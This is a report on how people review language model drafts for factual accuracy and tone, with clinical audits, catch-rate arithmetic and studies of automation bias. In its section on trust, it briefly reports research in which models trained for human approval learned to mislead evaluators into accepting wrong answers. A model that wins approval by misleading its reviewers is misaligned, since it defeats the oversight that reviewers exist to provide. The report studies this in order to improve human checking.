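# Human review of language model output for factual accuracy and tone

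## What a reviewer checks for and how a review is scored

In human review of language model output, a person (the reviewer) reads text that a model has written (the draft) and corrects, rejects or approves it before anyone sends, files or publishes it. Reviewers include a doctor signing a visit note that software wrote from a recording of the consultation, a lawyer reading a generated brief before filing it, an editor checking a generated summary, a consultant checking a report for a client, and a rater whom an AI company pays to grade its model's answers. In *Hallucination to Truth*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) name news, healthcare, education and law as fields where the accuracy of these models now directly affects decisions.

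### Why a false sentence reads like a true one

A language model is a program that predicts text. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside it until it is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large collection of writing. Further training shapes it to follow instructions. To produce a draft, the model computes a probability for every possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. No step checks whether the sentence is true, and a wrong date fits a sentence as well as a right one. Many products add a web search or give the model a document to work from, which helps, but the model still generates each sentence the same way.

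Content that is fluent and grammatical but inaccurate or unsupported is usually called hallucination, a definition Alansari and Luqman (2025) give in *Large Language Models Hallucination*. They point out that older, cruder language models often produced nonsense, so their errors were easy to spot. Modern models are very fluent, meaning their text reads as smooth, confident and finished whether or not it is true.

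Some factual errors may be unavoidable. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) summarizes a statistical lower bound that Kalai and Vempala derived in 2024. It shows that even a well-calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often it is right, will produce some false statements on certain classes of facts. OpenAI partly blames testing. In a September 2025 post quoted in Futurism's *Lie With A Smile*, the company wrote that most evaluations reward "guessing rather than honesty about uncertainty". If a test penalizes a wrong answer no more than "I don't know", guessing is always the better strategy.

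For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Many answers were accurate, but some gave outdated facts as current or left out necessary caveats. Chris Morris, the charity's chief executive, said that the chatbots used the same confident tone either way, according to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the test by TRT Haber. In one example from the test, Google's Gemini answered that 12,210 migrants had crossed to Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. The fact-checkers worked out that this was the total up to August 1 (14,526) minus the arrivals in July (2,316). The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the arrivals of August 1, an error that a reader couldn't spot from the number alone.

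### Four kinds of fault

Suppose a heating engineer sends this note to a housing office:

> I inspected the boiler at 14 Mill Lane on Tuesday. The pressure valve is probably worn, but I can't be sure until I open it up. I'll fit a new one on 9 May. Until then nobody should set the heating above 60 degrees. Mrs Okafor on the second floor has had no hot water for eleven days and is upset.

The office asks a language model to turn the note into a letter to Mrs Okafor, and gets this:

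> Dear Mrs Okafor, Great news! Our engineer inspected your boiler on Tuesday and found that the pressure valve is worn. A certified technician will fit a new one on 19 May. Thank you for your patience, and have a wonderful week!

The wrong date is an added error, which is anything in the draft that is false or unsupported by its source. "Certified" is also an added error, though a milder one, since the engineer's note contains nothing about certificates.

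An omission is something the reader needs that is in the source but missing from the draft. The missing warning about 60 degrees is an omission. The draft also doesn't mention that Mrs Okafor is upset, but this isn't a fault because she already knows and doesn't need to be told.

A lost qualification is an error in which the draft drops a hedge, condition or limit from the source, making the statement stronger. An example is changing "probably worn" to "worn" in a description of a valve. The change will matter if the engineer opens the valve and finds it sound.

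Reviewers also check tone, which is the attitude towards the reader and subject that the wording conveys, such as warmth, certainty or formality. For example, "Great news!" is a bad opening for a letter to someone who has gone eleven days without hot water. The letter could be insulting even if a reviewer had corrected every fact in it.

To check a draft like this methodically, a reviewer breaks it into claims that can each be checked separately. The letter's second sentence contains at least two. The claim that the engineer inspected the boiler on Tuesday is correct, but the claim about the valve goes beyond what is in the note. A quick reader who confirms the first half of the sentence may well accept the rest without checking it.

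Real drafts contain the same faults, and the consequences can be more serious. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, products that listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note. In one chest-pain consultation, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording, but the draft recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. In another case, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the draft included the advice and omitted the diagnosis. One note listed an electrocardiogram as already done when the patient still had to arrange it with reception.

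Of the 618 failures that Fox and colleagues verified, 63% were wrong or invented statements and 23% were omissions. The rest were misplaced text or fit no category. They classed hardened statements, such as the one about the electrocardiogram, as wrong output, and they had no category for tone. In other audits of scribes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Fox and colleagues argue that differences in how the auditors counted could alone produce a gap this large.

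### False in the world, or absent from the source

The definition of an added error covers both claims that the source does not support and claims that are false, and a reviewer needs different materials to find each. The source does not support the word "certified", though the technician who comes to Mill Lane may well be certified. Conversely, if the engineer had meant 12 May but typed 9 May, a letter that gave 9 May would match its source and still be false.

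Researchers use "factuality" for agreement with the world and "faithfulness" for agreement with the source. They also divide unfaithful text into "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the source, and "extrinsic" ones, which add to it. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) traces this distinction to research on automatic summaries. In the letter, 19 May is intrinsic and "certified" is extrinsic. Alansari and Luqman note that extrinsic additions can often be accurate, because the model has picked them up elsewhere. Their example is an answer about *Pride and Prejudice*'s author which adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. A reader who has only the source cannot tell whether that is true.

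A reviewer who compares a summary with its source is testing faithfulness, and will pass any mistake copied from the source. A reviewer who checks the summary from general knowledge is testing factuality, and will pass a plausible detail that nobody said. Missing an invented detail is serious in a medical note or witness statement, because the record is supposed to show what happened in the consultation or interview. For example, a note should not say "no known allergies" if nobody asked about allergies during the consultation, even if the patient has none.

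### Catch rate, false alarms and escaped errors

The catch rate is the share of errors in a text that the reviewer finds and corrects. A reviewer who underlines a wrong date but sends the letter without correcting it has not caught the error. An error still in the text when it goes out is an escaped error. A false alarm is a correct passage that the reviewer marks as wrong. Any score should include false alarms, because a reviewer who marked every sentence would have a perfect catch rate but be of no use. Rahman and colleagues list precision and recall among the standard scores for fact-checking systems. Recall corresponds to the catch rate, and precision is the share of marked passages that are wrong.

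Here is how the numbers work together. An office produces 200 drafts in a month, and 20 of them contain one error each, so 10% are faulty. The reviewer's catch rate is 35%, close to what doctors managed in the study of patient messages that the next section describes. The reviewer therefore corrects 7 drafts and misses 13. The office sends out 13 faulty drafts among 200, or 6.5% where it would have been 10%. In general:

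share of faulty drafts after review = share before review × (1 − catch rate)

That formula assumes one error per faulty draft. If a draft has two errors and the reviewer has an independent 35% chance of catching each, the reviewer fixes both only about 12% of the time (0.35 × 0.35). If the reviewer also raises false alarms by marking a correct passage in 9 of the 180 sound drafts, only 7 of the 16 marked drafts contain an error. A false alarm can also introduce an error if it leads the reviewer to replace a correct date with a wrong one.

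An office can't do this arithmetic from its ordinary records, which might show how many errors the reviewer corrected but not how many the drafts contained. If a log shows seven corrections last month, the reviewer may have caught every error or, if there were twenty, missed most of them. A fall in corrections is also ambiguous, since it could mean better drafts or less attentive reading.

To measure how well a reviewer catches errors, a researcher can plant known errors in some drafts, mix these with sound drafts, and count how many of the errors the reviewer corrects. The researcher uses the sound drafts to measure false alarms. The results depend on the errors chosen, which may be easier or harder to notice than those a model makes by itself. Reviewers who suspect a test may also read more carefully than usual.

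Planting errors is also harder than it sounds. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built a test for software that checks clinical notes. They had hoped to use clinicians' notes from the same consultations as the answer key, but all 98 of the clinicians' notes they audited disagreed with the transcript on at least one material point. The average was 10.7 such points per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. People drop qualifications too, and in one case "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis. The team therefore corrected the notes against the transcripts and made 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing a single known error. Only 71 of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact passed inspection. The rest failed mostly because the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the text no longer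 read naturally.

Alternatively, an independent auditor can examine the finished work more thoroughly and count the errors the reviewer missed. This captures errors that models really make, but the auditor also misses some and has to decide which are serious enough to count. Asking an expert to confirm a list of suspected errors provides only weak evidence that they are real. When Fox and colleagues had two clinicians judge samples from their scribe audit, one accepted 29 of 30 items as genuine failures and the other accepted 16 of 16, even though the audit had rejected 13 of those 46 items. The team acknowledges that they cannot tell from this result whether nearly all the flags were real or the clinicians tended to accept whatever someone had flagged.

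Two more terms describe how a competent person might miss an error. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. Over-reliance means accepting a model's wrong output when the person could have done better without the model. A clerk who has the engineer's note on the desk and still approves the wrong date, "19 May", is over-relying on the draft. If the note had been lost and the clerk had no way to know the date, the clerk would still miss the error, but the remedy would be to find the note.

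### How common errors are in 2026

The scribe audit gives one of the more careful current figures. Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through the three products, mostly in August 2026, and obtained 565 notes. An AI model proposed 13,678 possible errors. Two models from different developers then tried to refute the 5,898 that looked important enough to check, and a third settled disagreements. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. The products had no access to patient records, which they might have in a real clinic. The figure falls to 24.8% if we exclude the invented names, sexes and dates that a record might have prevented.

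The failure rate depended heavily on how strict the checkers were. When the team re-examined a fifth of the notes under different review standards, the share with a verified failure ranged from 28% to 97%. The published figure was near the strict end. Notes written by people are not an error-free baseline either. One vendor's study, which Fox and colleagues cite, reported hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and in 20% of the notes physicians wrote for the same visits.

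For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) spent 40 days in March and April 2026 collecting the AI-written answers that Google places above its search results. They split the answers into 98,020 claims and compared each with the web pages that the answer cited. The cited pages contradicted 4.1% of the claims, and another 7.0% did not appear in the text that the researchers could retrieve. The total of 11% is an upper limit on unsupported claims, because their software could not fully capture forum threads and videos, and some pages may have changed. The credibility of a cited site had little to do with whether it supported the claim, so reviewers need to open the cited page even when the site is reputable.

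If 11% of claims are unsupported, the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim is much higher. WashU (2026), the researchers' university, reported that only 41.9% of the overviews had support for every claim. A reviewer told that a system is "89% accurate" should ask whether the percentage counts claims or whole answers, because reviewers approve whole drafts and one bad claim is enough to spoil a draft.

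Newer models make fewer mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports substantially fewer factual errors than with the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested both models on conversations that users had flagged as containing errors, so the result shows an improvement but not how often errors occur in everyday work. The remaining errors are also less obvious. According to *Beyond Literal Summarization*, current models tend less towards outright fabrication and more towards plausible statements that nobody can verify. One patient in the scribe audit said that a pain had "started yesterday", and the note gave its onset as "mid-morning on August 9, 2026". Fox and colleagues expected a clinician signing the note to overlook details like that, but they did not test this.

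## How many errors reviewers catch in an ordinary read-through

Patients at many American clinics can message their doctor through a website or app called a patient portal. By 2025, more than 100 health systems were using generative AI to help doctors with these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Typically, the model drafts a reply and the doctor checks it. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors do this checking in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*.

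### Four flawed replies out of eighteen

Biro and colleagues recruited 20 practicing primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. In a simulated exercise, each physician worked through 18 patient messages, editing the AI's draft replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained significant errors:

- One had a typo in the name of a medication.
- One gave COVID-19 vaccination guidance that was out of date.
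- One failed to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One offered generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

In a study of AI-generated drafts of replies to patient portal messages, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, a catch rate of 25% to 35%, according to the medical reference service epocrates. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, from the primary care education site PcMED Project, reports that physicians missed two-thirds of the four flawed drafts on average, and that only one physician dealt with all four. Review reduced the share of messages with errors from 22% to about 15%.

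For each flawed draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians (7 to 9 people) sent the text unedited. Since 13 to 15 missed the error, another 4 to 8 must have edited the draft without fixing it. An office that counts every edited draft as properly reviewed would record those messages as successes.

The typo and the vaccination advice were wrong statements, visible on the page. The other two errors were mainly omissions, because the patient's message contained warning signs that the draft didn't respond to. Omissions might be harder to catch. O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, argue this in a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, on the grounds that a reviewer has to recognize what is absent. In this experiment the difference hardly showed. Fox and colleagues put the physicians' catch rate at about a quarter to a third for omissions and for objective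 errors alike. (Software checkers are much worse at omissions than at added errors, as a later section explains.)

Four errors are too few to support a firm conclusion, though. The ketoacidosis draft is also hard to classify, since it wrongly blames a stomach virus and also leaves out a warning. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged it, even though the child's symptoms were in the message they were answering. Evidently, having that message on the screen didn't ensure that they compared the draft with it.

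In a survey after the exercise, 19 physicians called the drafts helpful, 18 trusted the AI's performance and 15 believed the drafts were safe to use. Only one physician had dealt with all four errors, so at least 14 of those 15 had just sent a reply containing a mistake. Their good opinion had some basis, because most of the drafts were sound and 16 physicians agreed that the tool reduced their mental workload. But doctors don't know about the errors they overlook, so a survey of their opinions can't measure how many they missed.

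In a real inbox, unlike in the exercise, doctors can ignore the draft and write their own reply. They usually do, judging by the 23 studies that Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. Staff used 12% of the drafts in one live system (English and colleagues, 2024) and 20% in another (Garcia and colleagues, 2024). In a third system, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8%, but staff sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing (Afshar and colleagues, 2024).

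Errors in discarded drafts never reach a patient, so fewer errors probably escape per message than the simulation suggests. But the usage figures don't measure how often doctors catch errors in the drafts they do use. A doctor may discard a draft because it is clumsy or irrelevant, and the stomach-virus reply seemed to be neither. These systems date from 2023 and 2024, and habits may have changed since.

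### Reviews that caught more

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) tested a model that drafts discharge notes for emergency patients. Six emergency physicians in Seoul first wrote notes for 50 past cases themselves. After an hour's break, they edited the model's drafts for the same cases in a different order. The researchers audited the 50 drafts and found one fabrication, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it, but the least experienced left it in.

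That result is much better than the one for patient messages, but it comes from six readings of a single error. The physicians had also written up the same patient shortly before. Someone who remembers the case can spot a made-up splint without checking the draft against anything, but most reviewers don't have that advantage.

The audit also found six omissions. Song and colleagues looked for the missing items in the notes the physicians had written from scratch and found that 21 of the 36 notes had left out the same thing. They infer that the items were not critical to safety, but this is shaky because doctors leave out important things too. In one collection of clinicians' notes that Fox and colleagues compared with transcripts, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies, and graders rated a third of all discrepancies as critical. Song and colleagues checked the omissions only against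 the notes from the first session, so their audit doesn't show how often reviewers caught omissions in the drafts they edited.

Three other emergency physicians scored all the notes without knowing which were which. On a five-point scale for correctness, the raw drafts averaged 4.45, the edited drafts 4.38 and the physicians' own notes 4.20. The scorers agreed rather poorly about correctness, and the drop after editing was no longer significant when the researchers counted only each scorer's first look at a case. Editing made the notes more concise and took a median of 32 seconds per note, compared with 69.5 seconds for writing one from scratch.

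The review by O'Kane and colleagues gives a more impressive figure. In a section on clinicians' editing and approval, it says that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those percentages match the results in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), a study of 217 notes that doctors dictated in 2016. The software transcribed speech and did not use today's language models. The percentages are the shares of notes with at least one error that could plausibly change how a reader interpreted the note.

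Two different people reviewed each of these notes. A professional transcriptionist edited the software's text first, and the doctor who had dictated it then checked and signed the result. Zhou and colleagues compared every version with a careful transcription of the recording:

| Stage | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software's text | 468 | 63.6% |
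| After the transcriptionist | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor signed | 21 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists removed 91% of these errors, and the doctors then removed about half of the rest. So most of the reduction came from trained specialists whose job was to correct text, a step that O'Kane and colleagues don't mention. An office where people glance over their own messages before sending them has no such step.

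Some of the doctors apparently didn't read their notes closely, or at all. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a row of question marks for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen of the 217 signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Both reviews also missed an error in an oxycodone prescription. The doctor had dictated a dose every four hours "PRN", meaning as needed, but the signed note said only every four hours, which still reads as a normal instruction.

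Many of the errors in the software's text were easier to see. It had turned "follow up in 3 to 5 d" into "neck veins are evaluated", and "serial" into "cereal". A language model seldom makes errors like these, so the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% is a poor guide to how much review would improve its drafts.

### What doctors change in AI-drafted visit notes

Hospitals that use AI scribes can compare each draft with the note the doctor signed. These comparisons draw on real work and provide far more material than any experiment. Like any log of corrections, though, they leave out the errors that reviewers missed.

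At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked each physician to rate about 20 drafts for errors. Most rated fewer, for a total of 356 drafts (4.7% of the notes). The physicians reported omissions in 18% of these drafts, invented information in 11.5%, and real information in the wrong place or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they found an error that they thought could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft contained an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which wasn't the plan, and another left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed.

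If the rated drafts were typical, the full set of 7,545 contained about 400 with an error that serious. The true number could well be higher, because the physicians rated notes of their own visits, usually a few hours later, and nobody checked the notes against recordings for errors they had missed. In a study by Bergman and colleagues (2026), which Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a vendor's notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Some of the difference must be false alarms by the automated reviewer and some must be errors that the clinicians missed, but we can't work out the split from the two percentages alone.

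Taylor and colleagues also obtained editing figures for 960 of the notes. The median physician edit changed 9% of the words, and 143 notes (14.9%) went into the record unedited. Some of these may have needed no edits, since the physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another changed 69.3%. The drafts can't have differed that much in quality from one physician to another, so much of this variation probably reflects specialty and taste. Counting edits is therefore a crude way to judge how carefully someone reviews.

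Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, sorted 713 edits by subject, from 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. An edit could belong to several categories.

| Subject of the edit | Share of edits |
| --- | --- |
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
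| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |
| Empathy, rapport or politeness | 3.1% |

Many edits corrected specific facts. One clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", giving the epilepsy drug a usable dose, and another changed a hospitalization to an emergency department visit. Only 29 edits changed how certain a statement was, and these generally weakened it, for example by changing "due to" to "likely due to".

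That number may be low because the drafts rarely overstated anything, or because doctors look for drugs, doses and tests and overlook a missing "likely". Guo and colleagues can't tell which, because they sampled only notes that clinicians had edited and didn't check whether the drafts or the corrections were right. Some edits, such as shortening "right arm" to "R arm" or adding details that a specialist likes to see, had nothing to do with errors. The study is useful for seeing what clinicians pay attention to, but it can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

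### Why the catch rates differ

Fox and colleagues collected other published figures for human reviewers. Bedi and colleagues (2026) had clinicians look for omissions with the source document beside the text, and the clinicians found 50.4% of them. Shen and colleagues (2026) asked twelve radiologists to find missing words in reports. Each radiologist caught between 42% and 92% of them, and the average was 61.8%.

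Two physicians also took the MEDEC test, in which each clinical text is either correct or contains one wrong statement. They classified 81% and 69% of the texts correctly. These scores include correct texts they passed as well as faulty texts they flagged, so they aren't catch rates and can't be compared directly with the other, lower scores.

| Study | Reviewers and errors | What they could check against | Share caught |
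| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 physicians, four flawed replies | Patient's message, own knowledge | 25–35% for each error |
| Song and colleagues | 6 physicians, one invented procedure | Case record, memory of writing the same note | 5 of 6 physicians |
| Zhou and colleagues, first review | Transcriptionists, dictation errors | Recording | 91% |
| Zhou and colleagues, second review | Signing doctors, errors left by the transcriptionists | Mainly memory | 49% |
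| Bedi and colleagues | Clinicians, omissions | Source document | 50.4% |
| Shen and colleagues | 12 radiologists, missing words | The report itself | 42–92% |

The figures for the two reviews of dictated notes are net reductions, so they would hide any new errors that a reviewer introduced.

Access to the source is the most obvious difference. The transcriptionists had the recording and did best. The doctors who signed the notes did worse without it, but the two groups aren't directly comparable because the transcriptionists had already removed the easy errors. Even the clinicians who had a source beside them missed half the omissions, and Fox and colleagues consider that figure optimistic for ordinary work. In the dictation study, two trained annotators compared notes with an accurate transcription, and each missed about 22% of the errors the other found. Most of the errors that only one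 of them marked were trivial changes to ordinary words.

The kind of error probably matters at least as much. A missing word often leaves a broken sentence, which a radiologist can notice without knowing anything about the patient. A doctor who has just written up the case can easily notice an invented splint. The errors in the replies to patients were harder to catch because the text was coherent. To find them, the reviewer had to know the current vaccination guidance, or reconsider the child's symptoms and reach a different diagnosis from the one in the draft.

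None of these studies compared hurried reviewers with unhurried ones, so they don't show whether lack of time explains the poor results. The emergency physicians caught the invented procedure while spending about half a minute on a typical note. The doctors in the dictation study took a median of nearly a day to sign a note after getting it back, but that delay doesn't measure how long they spent reading it.

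Simulations may also make reviewers look better or worse than they are. A physician in an experiment has never met the patient in the message and knows that no real patient will suffer from a mistake, but may read more carefully because it is a test. Of the studies described in detail here, only the dictation study checked signed notes from real work against an independent record of what the doctor had said, and it predates language models.

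The samples are too small to show which of the four errors was hardest to catch. When 5 out of 20 physicians catch an error, the 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for chance in which physicians took part) runs from about 11% to 47%. For 7 out of 20, it runs from 18% to 57%, which overlaps most of the first range. For the invented procedure, 5 out of 6 gives a range of 44% to 97%.

These ranges don't account for which errors were chosen. Twenty physicians read the same four flawed drafts, so the experiment contains 80 readings but only four errors, and a different four might have produced a quite different result. The experiment is good evidence that competent doctors can overlook dangerous mistakes in drafts they have just reviewed, since 19 of the 20 let at least one error through, but it is weak evidence that the catch rate for other kinds of drafts will be close to one-third.

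All of these reviewers also worked on medical text, mostly in their own field. A lawyer checking citations or a consultant checking a client report faces different errors and has different sources available, so there is no good reason to expect the same percentages. Later sections cover two narrower tasks, paid raters judging single sentences and people verifying figures that a model has extracted.

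## How trust in fluent text reduces checking and harms the finished work

Most of the physicians who missed errors in the experiment on patient messages said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance. That trust may help explain why they missed so many errors, but the experiment couldn't show this. Other researchers have studied the connection more directly, by recording how often people check a chatbot's answers and by deliberately supplying wrong ones.

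### Why polished text gets less scrutiny

A person's writing style is a slight indication of how reliable the text is. Someone who knows little about boilers tends to write about them vaguely or misuse a technical term, and a careful reader notices and trusts the text less. A language model's style doesn't indicate reliability in this way, so readers who still treat smoothness and confidence as signs of accuracy will trust some sentences that they shouldn't.

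Trust matters because people rarely check statements at random. They check when something bothers them, such as an odd word or a figure that looks too high, and a polished sentence may contain nothing of the kind. For example, a clerk who doesn't doubt the wrong date in the letter to Mrs Okafor has no reason to reopen the engineer's note, and so comes to believe that the engineer is coming on 19 May.

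Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a machine's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with using a tool such as a calculator for part of a task while continuing to think about the result. In their account, fluent and confident output makes people more willing to accept an answer and weakens the mental signals that would normally make them stop and think.

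Seeing the AI's output first may make this worse. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. Most reviewers are in that position because they read the draft first. The emergency physicians in Seoul, most of whom deleted an invented splint, were an exception because they had already written their own notes on the same patients.

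There is some direct evidence that wording affects how many errors people notice. In 2023, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told several models to write either assertively or in a cautious, uncertain way. They hid these instructions from paid raters, who marked the errors in each text, and then compared the raters' marks with their own more careful reading of a sample. The raters missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in the assertive texts. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' own reading found fewer. (The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.)

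The models in that experiment are long out of date, but the result is about readers, and there is no obvious reason why readers would have changed. The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers supplied the "expert" marks themselves, which they acknowledge were not strictly unbiased. Training can add to the problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to win human approval. The models got hardly any better at the tasks, but evaluators with limited time accepted more of their wrong answers.

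A chatbot's friendly manner can have a similar effect. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) randomly assigned people to a warm or a neutral chatbot, and those with the warm one agreed with its wrong answers more often. They also cite Anderl and colleagues (2024), who found that when information comes in a conversation rather than in static text, people consider it more credible and are worse at spotting inaccuracies.

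None of this was professional review, though. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias worse, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly. It also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the machine's advice contained no prose at all. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale, next to a rating that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell steeply:

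| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

So people can over-rely on a machine even when it outputs only a category. Fluent text probably increases this over-reliance, but nobody has measured by how much in the kind of work that reviewers do. If an office instructs its model to write more hesitantly, its reviewers may still not check properly.

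### How often people question an answer or open a source

Records of real conversations show what people do when nobody has asked them to review anything. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, published one such analysis as its *AI Fluency Index*. It covers 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, in which software looked for 11 kinds of behavior, such as stating a goal or checking a fact. In 12.3% of the conversations Claude produced a finished item, for example a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users behaved differently in those conversations:

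| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced a finished item |
| --- | --- |
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Asked for further refinements | +9.7 |
| Questioned the model's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |

Users put more effort into telling Claude what they wanted and less into examining what they got. This fits the idea that people doubt work less when it looks finished. Lack of interest is an unlikely explanation, because users asked for more refinements in these conversations, and across the whole sample, users who asked for refinements were 5.6 times as likely to question the reasoning as those who didn't.

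These differences are only correlations, however, so they give reason to suspect that polish reduces checking but don't establish it. Anthropic suggests other explanations. Factual precision matters less in the design of a web page than in a legal analysis, so users may have had less to check. They may also have tested a program or shown a document to a colleague, and neither would appear in the conversation.

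Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined a much larger collection of 489,283 exchanges, each consisting of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of them, the user was responding to something that could be checked. Users asked for evidence, asked for confirmation or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these cases, and did none of these things in the rest.

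Users may have checked some of the other 71.3% in another window, or already known that the answer was right, but the records don't show this. Users also chose to share many of the conversations publicly, so those may not be typical. And requests for confirmation such as "Are you sure?" count as checking here, although they only send the question back to the system that gave the answer.

The answers often made checking difficult. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of them appealed to research, reports, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% included a written-out web address. The records may have lost some links. A phrase like "according to the agency's official notice" can make a claim sound already checked while giving the reader no source to open. Even so, users were generally more likely to check or dispute answers that appealed to an authority or expressed uncertainty.

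When a chatbot provides links, people seem to open few of them. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to put questions to nine chatbots and evaluate the accuracy of the answers. The rates at which students clicked on references or held the mouse over them to see a preview both stayed below 25% for every chatbot. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with about 22% for previews and 12% for clicks. The students were still satisfied with most of the chatbots, typically rating them above 4 out of 5.

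The sample was small and unrepresentative: twelve students answering general questions, such as why leaves change color. They had nothing to lose by being wrong, and they may have known some of the answers. But the researchers had told them to judge accuracy, so one might have expected them to open more sources than people normally do.

The experiment by Yazan and colleagues is more informative because the researchers knew which answers were wrong. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could search the web or consult any other source at any time, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Many people still accepted wrong answers.

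Whether participants checked an answer depended mainly on the person, particularly on how much they had trusted chatbots beforehand, and less on the properties of the answer. Some participants checked everything and others checked nothing. Neither habit is ideal for a reviewer, who has limited time and should spend most of it on the claims most likely to be wrong. These differences between people can also make averages misleading. An office whose staff check half of all drafts may have one person who checks every draft and another who checks none.

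Participants who checked with a second AI tool tended to be more accurate, but those who checked with ordinary web search did not. The people who chose each method may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that one method is better. It does show that counting visits to sources is a poor way to measure how many errors were caught.

### What wrong answers do to the work

Shaw and Nave measured the effect on accuracy in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven questions from a test whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker must work out the price of the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

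Some participants could open a chat with GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way. The first experiment, with 359 people, produced these results:

| Condition | Questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- |
| No AI available | 45.8% |
| AI available and giving the right answer | 71.0% |
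| AI available and giving the wrong answer | 31.5% |

Access to the AI raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong (the paper's summary gives 15). People with access were also more confident in their answers, averaging 77.0% compared with 65.3% for those without, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from the AI were not significantly less confident.

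Press reports say people accepted the AI's wrong answers either 73% or 80% of the time. Both figures are in the paper and count only the questions for which someone opened the chat and got a wrong answer. In the first experiment, people followed the wrong answer in 79.8% of those cases. Across all the experiments, they followed it in 73.2%, rejected it and answered correctly in 19.7%, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly in 7.1%.

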